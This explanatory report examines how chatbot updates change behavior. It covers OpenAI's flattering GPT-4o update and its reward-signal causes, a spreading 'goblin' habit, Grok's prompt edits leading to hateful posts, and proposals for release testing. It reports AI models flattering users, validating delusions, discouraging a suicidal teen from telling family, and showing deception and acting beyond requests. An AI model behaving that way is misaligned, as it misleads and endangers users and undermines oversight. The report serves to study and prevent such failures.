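In late 2024, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports that people who used ChatGPT longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the month, and socialized less with other people.

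The study cannot show that heavy use caused these problems. The researchers randomly assigned whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and what kind of subject they discussed, but not how long they talked. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and also spend more evenings with ChatGPT, even if ChatGPT has no effect on loneliness. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this doesn't account for what happened to them afterward.

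The study also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly on average during the month, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Comparing the two voices comes closest to testing a change of tone. System prompts made one more professional and the other more expressive and emotionally engaging. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people using text. But that adjustment can distort the comparison, because the format itself changed how long people talked, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's simpler summary of the result was that voice mode made no difference.

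The professional voice was not clearly safer. Among people who talked for longer, those who used it socialized less and used the chatbot more compulsively than those who used text. The professional voice also failed to offer support in about 13% of its messages, compared with 8% for the engaging voice. In the British trial, people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest model at the end were several times more likely to feel worse afterward than people who said goodbye to any other version. A company that makes its chatbot curt because it worries about users' attachment may harm some of the people it wants to protect.

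Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to have more than thirty AI assistants blocked for either two weeks or, in the control group, one day. The longer block reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with the control group. People also saw others in person more often and felt more social support, but their mood and general well-being did not change. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD, although only 442 people answered that survey.

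This is stronger evidence than the MIT study that using chatbots can make people lonelier, but it concerns use as a whole, not tone. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. Some said that without it they asked friends, relatives or colleagues instead. If that explains the result, a chatbot with a neutral tone would have the same effect. People who used ChatGPT for more minutes a day gained no more from stopping than lighter users did, which is evidence against the idea that each extra minute adds loneliness. Participants knew which group they were in. The study also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the effect might differ for others.

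Research on companion apps is no more conclusive. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, but people weren't randomly assigned to it, so it may not have been the cause. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people.

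### What people choose is not a safe guide

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it was easy to talk to and understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Many people may therefore end up with a sycophantic personality when a chatbot offers a choice, as ChatGPT does.

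Users' reactions to a chatbot's tone can feed back into its training. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported from interviews with OpenAI employees that, in the company's A/B test of the update it withdrew in April 2025, users preferred the flattering version and were more likely to return daily. A social media feed has a similar feedback loop, but a chatbot's can affect the wording of every reply, including replies to people who never rated anything.

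Short tests make the problem worse. In the British trial, the warm versions lost 62% of their initial advantage in engagement within a month. A company that chose between a warmer and a plainer version after one conversation would overestimate how much its users would enjoy the warmer one in the long run and underestimate how much they would come to like the plainer one. Some complaints after a cooler update may therefore be temporary.

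### The trial that is missing

No company appears to have published an experiment that gave a real default update to randomly chosen chatbot users and followed their lives for months. OpenAI's test of the flattering update made a suitable comparison but, as far as anyone has reported, measured preference and return visits, not decisions or relationships. The published experiments measured decisions and relationships more carefully, but they paid participants, usually told them what to talk about, and compared versions that differed more than they would in an ordinary update. The longest randomized comparisons of tone lasted four weeks. Most used GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, which are now well behind the models people use. A newer model might flatter less, or more convincingly.

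Even a good trial could miss effects that appear only when everyone has the update. In the experiments on personal conflicts, only one side had consulted the chatbot. Suppose that after a quarrel each person has a 50% chance of trying to make peace, independently of the other. In 25% of quarrels, neither will try. If a flattering update lowers the chance to 45% for one of them, that figure rises to 27.5%. If both use the updated chatbot, it rises to about 30%. In a test on a small fraction of users, most of those with the update would quarrel with people who don't have it, so the test would detect only about half of the eventual increase.

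## How have small chatbot updates gone wrong?

OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI have explained in some detail how their chatbot updates went wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users, and withdrew it within days. From late 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins more and more often, for no obvious reason. In May and July 2025, changes to a few lines of instructions led xAI's chatbot, Grok, to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations and later to praise Hitler. The companies know things about these failures that no outsider could find out, but they also have reason to present themselves well. It therefore helps that journalists and programmers looked into the GPT-4o and Grok cases independently.

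### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

In its release notes for April 25, 2025, OpenAI told users that GPT-4o had become better at choosing when to save memories and at solving scientific problems, and mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". Users found the changes obvious. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A week after the release, OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also fed people's doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse.

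The fault came from post-training, where the result depends on which reward signals the company uses and how it weights them. The April update combined several changes, including changes to memory, the use of feedback and the freshness of the training data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An invented example shows how this could happen even if each change looked harmless alone. In the example, the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the primary signal makes up 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. A change that lowers this share by 10 percentage points, to 70%, still leaves the frank answer ahead,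 by 7.1 to 6.9. Two such changes together lower the share to 60%, and the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no figures for the weights and described no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Memory seemed to make the flattery worse in some conversations, but OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

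### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing a model, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions without involving users. The results were generally good, including those on behavior. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered deliberate misuse and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too nice to someone with a bad business plan. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

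OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who got the new model liked it. The company judged such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Ratings had also helped to train the model, so the test was a poor check on it, much as "meaningful social interactions" had been a poor check on Facebook's ranking.

The only warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who talk to each new model before release in what the company calls a "vibe check". By OpenAI's account, some of these testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company chose to trust its good results over the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

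The newspaper's account describes a clearer warning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously, and reported that the winning version, known internally as HH, was chosen from many candidates. It did well on daily return rates, which had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT. But the Model Behavior team, which handled the chatbot's tone, found that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

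A Slack channel about sycophancy is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged it, unless the company meant only the formal testing. Employees may remember a warning as clearer than it was after events prove it right, while a company that ignored the warning would prefer to remember it as vague. In both accounts, specialists had doubts before the release, but the company gave more weight to favorable numbers from users.

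### Five days to withdraw it, and what replaced it

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and everyone had it by Friday. Users complained right away. The company watched feedback and internal data for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started moving people back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The rollback was complete by Tuesday, April 29, five days after the release began.

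The emergency edit to the system prompt was a stopgap for a fault in the model itself, but it briefly misled people about the cause. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the model had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. OpenAI did not publish its prompts, but an outsider had extracted the old and new texts from the chatbot. The programmer Willison (2025) compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", while the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said that the old line wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been there for much longer.

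OpenAI said the restored version, known internally as GG, had "more balanced" behavior. It was probably more balanced than HH, but it was still flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. When OpenAI announced GG on March 27, it described GPT-4o in its notes as "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative" and gave no hint of this problem.

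According to the newspaper, OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and the company didn't want to lose those gains. Changes made in post-training generally present this difficulty. If a company restores an older model to undo a change in manner, it also loses the abilities that the newer model gained.

### Reports of people in crisis

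The first signs of trouble came in March 2025, before HH existed, when Altman and other leaders began to get emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI had a team that investigated fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, but it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress or self-harm.

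By November, The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. The chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and took his own life in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By late November, the company faced five wrongful-death suits.

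HH was the default for only about four days, so it can't account for most of these cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries instead blame a series of updates in 2025 that made ChatGPT more like a confidant, and GPT-4o remained the default until August. The transcripts make it plausible that the chatbot worsened some people's delusions. But reporters happened to find these cases, and, as with OpenAI's estimate of users in crisis, there is no comparison group to show how many people would have had a crisis anyway.

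GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognizing mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. In October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

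### The goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. The company began counting the model's verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across the words a few times. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The model mostly used the words as metaphors, as when someone calls a fault in a program "a little goblin". OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

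A few months later, with GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, and OpenAI found that one of them, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, which explained part of the habit. The larger cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. Researchers compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the sets of tasks they checked, the signal tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures.

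None of this explained the third of goblins that appeared in answers to people who hadn't chosen the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was working under the Nerdy prompt. But as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. If the rate doubled in Nerdy answers, it roughly doubled in ordinary ones too, though from a much lower starting point. OpenAI's explanation is a loop:

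1. Under the Nerdy prompt, the model writes several answers to a question, and the reward signal favors the playful ones.
2. Some of those playful answers happen to mention a goblin, so training makes goblins more likely along with playfulness.
3. Goblins begin to turn up in more of the model's answers. Some appear without the Nerdy prompt, because one set of internal numbers produces both kinds of answer.
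4. Engineers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for later training.
5. The model learns from those examples to mention goblins even where no reward encourages it, and its new answers can become examples in their turn.

The evidence for the first three steps is good because OpenAI measured the scores and mention rates directly. The last two steps are likely but less certain. OpenAI searched the example answers used to train its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins, but it did not describe retraining the model without those examples to see whether the habit disappeared.

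OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first counted mentions of goblins. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone knew the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction there to suppress the mentions.

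The goblin mentions harmed nobody. But suppose the optional personality had been a supportive one, and its reward signal had slightly favored answers that took the user's side in a quarrel. The same steps could have spread that tendency to people who had never chosen the personality, and then to the next model. It would also have been harder to find, because there is no word to search for when a model agrees with somebody who is wrong. A computer can count the word "goblin" in a billion answers, but OpenAI still discovered only later that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

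But a harmful tendency might not spread as easily as a harmless one. Presumably nothing in OpenAI's training penalized goblins, whereas companies do reward accuracy, which works against flattery. The April 2025 update showed that other rewards can outweigh the reward for accuracy.

### Grok's instructions in May 2025

People on X, Musk's social network, can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt for these replies. That day, Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and HBO with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk has promoted and a South African court has rejected. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on white farmers.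 A chatbot's answers normally vary, but Golbeck noticed that Grok's replies kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had written an instruction that applied far more widely than intended.

The replies had largely stopped by Thursday. Late that day, xAI said that an employee had bypassed its review process and made an "unauthorized modification" directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not name the employee, and it had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review.

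A similar incident had occurred in February, when users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and xAI removed it once users pointed it out. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Babuschkin stressed the person had previously worked at OpenAI. If xAI's explanations are accurate, twice in three months one person acting alone was able to change what Grok told everybody on X.

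### Grok's instructions in July 2025

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the weekend, the company added lines to Grok's published prompt telling it to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could back them up. By the morning of Tuesday, July 8, users were complaining that Grok had moved to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new prompt.

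Grok's posts that Tuesday were far worse. The chatbot made antisemitic insinuations about a user's surname, named Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into going further, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes. At 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, xAI switched off Grok's replies on X.

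Four days later, xAI (2025) blamed a different change from the weekend's edit. It said that an update to the surrounding software at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had accidentally added a block of old instructions to the prompt, where they stayed for 16 hours. The company's staff tried removing instructions to find which ones caused the behavior, and identified three. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". The third told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, which meant matching hateful posts when someone tagged it beneath them.

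ChatGPT's prompt had also told the model to match the user's tone, apparently for months, without any comparable result. An instruction's effect depends on the surrounding instructions and on the text the model receives. In ChatGPT, that text came from a user in a private conversation, but anybody on X could set the tone of a public thread.

Journalists mostly blamed the line about being "politically incorrect". In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) quoted Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, as saying that a single sentence can "fundamentally change" a chatbot's responses. The timing fits both explanations. Users had noticed a political tilt by Tuesday morning, which the weekend's edit could explain, while the worst posts came after the accidental change on Monday night. The two sets of instructions also encouraged similar behavior,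 so they may have reinforced each other. xAI used a sensible method to find the three lines, but it did not publish the results, and it had an interest in blaming an accident rather than a decision.

The evidence is better for the political tilt than for the hate speech. The New York Times applied prompts xAI had used at different times to Grok and asked it 41 political questions written by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right by July 11, especially on government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version of Grok sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. The test was close to a controlled experiment on a prompt edit, but it used single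 questions rather than the public threads in which Grok had echoed extremists.

The reforms xAI promised in May did not prevent the July failure. The company says it tests Grok before releasing changes, but its tests did not stop the software update. The public could not have spotted the old instructions on GitHub either. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people never appeared in the history of the published prompts, because xAI updated that page by hand.

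Afterward, xAI deleted the old instructions, reran simulations of the threads that had triggered Grok's behavior, and added more monitoring and checks before release. According to NPR, it had removed the "politically incorrect" line on July 8, but The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported that the next prompt contained a similar line calling for "empirical evidence". By July 15, xAI had made more edits. In one, it told Grok 4, a newer model, to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In another, which Willison links to a "Hitler surname problem", it told Grok 4 not to trust what it found on the web about its identity. The model had apparently been finding coverage of the MechaHitler posts and treating it as a description of itself.

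### How the cases compare

| Case | How the behavior got in | Who noticed first | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | New reward signal combined with other changes | Expert testers before release, then users | 3 days to a prompt edit, 5 to a full rollback |
| Goblins, 2025–2026 | Reward for one personality spread to other answers and a later model | Users and a safety researcher | About 4 months from the first count, but too late for the next model |
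| Grok, May 2025 | Prompt edit without review | Users | Within about a day |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions added to the prompt by accident, after a deliberate edit | Users and xAI staff | 16 hours until xAI switched off replies |

The prompt failures appeared within hours, and xAI could stop them almost as fast. The goblins took months to trace because they came from a reward that applied to a small share of training, and because the company kept building new models while it looked for the cause. The GPT-4o problem fell between these two in how long it took to resolve, because OpenAI could restore the earlier model without first finding the cause.

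People, rather than automated tests, raised the first alarm each time. Automated tests may still catch bad updates, since an update that fails a test never reaches the public and rarely gets any press. But these failures were conspicuous, which made them easy for people to catch. Users could laugh at the soggy cereal cafe, and anyone on X could see Grok's posts. By contrast, GG, whose flattery was milder, had been the default for four weeks when HH replaced it. OpenAI did not withdraw GG in that time, and later went back to it.

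## What should be checked before an update is released?

OpenAI reviewed and approved the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. None of the release tests measured flattery, and the company overruled the staff who had doubts. A change review, meaning the checks and sign-off required before release, must therefore cover the right problems and give somebody the power to act on them.

The seven steps below would do both. Some are existing practice, at least at OpenAI, and others are public commitments. The rest are proposals that come from researchers or follow from the failures in the previous section.

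| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Write down the intended change | Proposal |
| Sort updates by risk | Proposal (OpenAI already sorts by capability) |
| Compare old and new versions on the same prompts | Existing practice at OpenAI, including long conversations |
| Test the combined update and its parts | Existing practice at OpenAI, though not for how the parts interact |
| Fix limits in advance | Mostly a proposal |
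| Name a person who can block release | Proposal (OpenAI has committed to letting behavior block a launch) |
| Record the reason when testers are overruled | Proposal (OpenAI has committed to giving testers more weight) |

### Write down what should change

The team making the update first writes a few sentences on what users should notice and what must stay the same. For the cover-letter example, it might write, "Acknowledge the person's effort in one short sentence. Keep the verdict, the reasons and the advice." Reviewers can then treat a softer verdict as a fault, when they might otherwise take it for part of the new tone.

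OpenAI can also test updates against a general standard, its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the model may adjust its tone in response to hints in a conversation, but should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only on explicit instructions. Under the Spec, the model should be warm but should not tell white lies that amount to sycophancy. An update that made the model friendlier but less frank would therefore breach the Spec, even if users liked it.

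The standard for tone has since become less detailed. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, describes a Spec reorganized around five values: serving what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people choose for themselves, and acting with care. The company also retired much of the guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objected that some of what OpenAI removed, such as kindness and curiosity, was more than style. Reviewers can still fail a flattering answer for dishonesty, but they have less guidance for judging whether a model is too familiar or too cold, so the statement for each update has to supply that detail.

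OpenAI treats a conflict between a model's behavior and the Spec as a serious bug, but says it may resolve it by changing either one. Reviewers should therefore settle which version of the Spec applies before they see any results.

OpenAI has also built a test from its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the version then in force. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads each answer together with the Spec and a note on what would comply, then scores the answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7. An answer passes if its median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5.3 Instant 84%.

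This test is too coarse for most small updates. It has fewer than three conversations for each point in the Spec, and the margin of error on a score of 84% is about 3 percentage points. Guo and Wolfe call it a low-resolution view based on simple, everyday requests. OpenAI has more detailed tests for particular problems.

### Sort updates by risk, not by effort

OpenAI already reviews some releases more thoroughly than others, mainly according to what the model can do. In May 2025, OpenAI said that it gave models near the frontier of capability extra checks for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. For big launches, it also published a system card, a report on a model's safety tests. A new personality for ChatGPT's default model could therefore reach everyone and still count as a minor release.

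It makes sense to base the amount of testing for a behavioral update on who will get the change, which traits it affects and how easily the company can undo it. A new date format for business customers needs little testing, but a warmer default for everyone needs a lot because it reaches people in distress and training for warmth can make a model less accurate. Changes to how readily the model disagrees, how it responds to a crisis or how it uses memory are also high-risk.

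Whether a change can be undone depends on its effects on users as well as on the software. A company can restore an old system prompt in minutes, but doing so doesn't repair a friendship that a user ended on the chatbot's advice. The amount of engineering work should play no part in this judgment, since a one-line edit to a prompt can have a large effect.

Sorting determines how much review an update gets, but every update should get some. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the GPT-4o failure, writing that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

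### Run the old and new versions side by side

Reviewers give both versions the same prompts and look at where the results differ. Suppose the old version passes 30 prompts that the new one fails, and the new version passes 10 that the old one fails. Reviewers set aside the prompts that both versions pass or both fail, since those don't help determine which is better. A split of 30 to 10 would rarely happen by chance, so the new version is probably worse. OpenAI used this method, called McNemar's test, to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with its predecessor.

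OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 version of GPT-5 Instant with an October 3 update, for which the company consulted more than 170 mental health experts. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93% on difficult conversations with people who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 51% to 98% on conversations about emotional reliance. Neither test existed when OpenAI released the August version, so the company made that version the default without knowing how badly it would do on them.

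The improvement is probably real but looks larger than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI built the tests from cases its existing models had handled badly, so the August version was likely to score low. The comparison also showed small losses on about 4,000 short factual questions, where accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. A reviewer who looked only at the intended change would have missed these losses.

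Long conversations need separate tests because a model's safeguards can weaken as an exchange goes on. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant in extended conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, using simulated users who react to the model's answers. It graded every reply, not only the last. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model was largely comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant.

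However, an average over all replies can hide a problem. If 98% of replies are acceptable and each conversation has 50 replies, conversations contain one bad reply on average. Reviewers should also count how many conversations contain at least one bad reply, and check whether the bad replies come late, when a person may be most absorbed.

Answer length can distort a comparison between models. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 3.0 points higher than its predecessor. But its answers were longer, and longer answers have more chances to earn marks. After adjusting for length, OpenAI put the gain at 1.8 points. A warmer model that adds a few sentences to every answer could look more helpful for the same reason.

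Difficult prompts show where a model fails, but not how often users will encounter those failures. OpenAI therefore estimated how often GPT-5.5, a more capable model, produced disallowed content on prompts resembling ordinary traffic, with identifying details removed. Reviewers need both kinds of prompt to check a change in tone.

### Test the combination as well as the parts

OpenAI already tests many small adjustments separately, combines them and evaluates the result. In April 2025, testing the combined model for sycophancy would probably have revealed the problem, but not which changes had caused it.

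To find which change caused a problem, engineers can make versions of the update that each leave out one change. With six changes, that takes seven models, including the complete one. Testing every combination would take 64. Even seven may be too many if each needs a long training run, so a company might reserve this method for high-risk updates or try it first on smaller models.

Reviewers should also test the exact text that the model will receive in use. xAI's July 2025 failure came from instructions that other software added to Grok's prompt, so a test of the published prompt would have missed them. OpenAI runs its standard safety tests without the surrounding safeguards. These tests are useful for checking the model's underlying behavior, but they can't reveal faults in the rest of the system.

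### Decide in advance what would stop the release

A company that sees the results before choosing a limit can easily find a reason to accept them. GPT-5.1 Instant, which OpenAI released in November 2025, was more conversational than the model it replaced. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), it did slightly worse than the October version on tests of mental health and emotional reliance. Early results from real users suggested that it did slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance. Both findings were uncertain because bad answers are rare and the A/B test was small.

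OpenAI released the model, said it was investigating further, and pointed out that the new model did better than the August version. The decision may have been reasonable, but the August version had failed almost half of the emotional reliance test, so beating it proved little. OpenAI also did not say how large a decline would have stopped the launch. If each update can be slightly worse than the one before, a few in a row can erase an earlier improvement. A limit should therefore apply to the total change from a fixed version as well as to the change in each update.

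Limits also have to allow for uncertainty. OpenAI described GPT-5.5 Instant as comparable to its predecessor wherever the difference was not statistically significant. The share of acceptable answers on hateful content fell from 90.4% to 82.7%, which was not significant, while a smaller fall on sexual content, from 85.7% to 80.6%, was significant. A decline can fail to reach significance only because the test is small, so under this rule a company that tests less can overlook larger declines.

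A safer rule would require evidence that any decline is smaller than the limit. If the limit is 2 percentage points, the whole confidence interval for the decline would have to be below 2 points. A company with too little data would have to test more before releasing the update.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant despite significant declines in its scores on sexual content and gore. The company relied on a safeguard outside the model to keep graphic erotic content from users, and on extra protections for people it believed to be under 18. An exception like that can be sensible, but a named person should have to approve it.

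In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan, of the research organization GovAI, proposes that companies designate an employee responsible for whether models follow their spec. For behavioral updates, that person would also need the authority to stop a release, which Facebook's integrity teams lacked, and should not have a user growth target.

If the person in charge overrules the testers, they should write a short, dated note recording what the testers said, why other evidence outweighed it, and what result after release would change the decision. Such a note from April 2025 would have settled the disagreement between OpenAI and some of its employees over whether anyone warned about sycophancy.

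### Has OpenAI kept its commitments of May 2025?

After withdrawing the flattering update, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as grounds to block a launch, even if the evidence was indirect and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It would let volunteers try some models before launch.

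OpenAI began testing for sycophancy within months. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, it reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the new default model and 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In October, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests.

The published record is less complete for later updates. OpenAI deliberately made GPT-5.1 more conversational, and users soon complained that it was overfamiliar, but the company's addendum on the model contains no sycophancy result. OpenAI says it has targeted tests of sycophancy, personality and style, so it may have run them without publishing the results.

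The clearest evidence that a model's behavior can stop its launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model was also willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back. OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block a model even from internal use.

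Deception was on the May 2025 list, so OpenAI has kept that part of its commitment in at least one important case. Nobody has reported that OpenAI stopped a launch because of personality. This is only weak evidence that it never has, since companies seldom announce the versions they reject, and OpenAI confirmed the Astra decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI now gives testers' doubts more weight.

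### What Anthropic, Google and xAI publish

When Chan wrote, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published model specs (Anthropic calls its spec a constitution). In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also reported automated tests of sycophancy and of whether the model encouraged users' delusions. Google's model cards for Gemini report changes from the previous model on a few automated safety measures, including the tone of refusals. Checking refusal tone is much narrower than checking whether the model flatters people.

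xAI has published a limit in advance, which is unusual. In its risk management framework of August 2025, it set a maximum dishonesty rate of 50% on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Three months later, it reported that Grok 4.1, which it promoted partly for its personality and emotional intelligence, came in just under that limit. The model's sycophancy rate was about 20%, compared with 7% for Grok 4. A limit set beforehand does little good if it is this loose, or if it doesn't cover the trait that an update is most likely to move.

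Chan also points out that xAI's framework described no measures against unauthorized changes to the system prompt, although an employee had made such a change in May.

### Why frontier safety frameworks leave this out

The industry's most formal reviews concern other dangers. Frontier safety frameworks set out how companies will manage severe risks from their most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion as well, but the company removed that category on April 15, 2025, nine days before it began releasing the flattering update.

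OpenAI said it left persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework because the framework should cover only risks that meet certain criteria. One criterion was that the risk could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It said it would address persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

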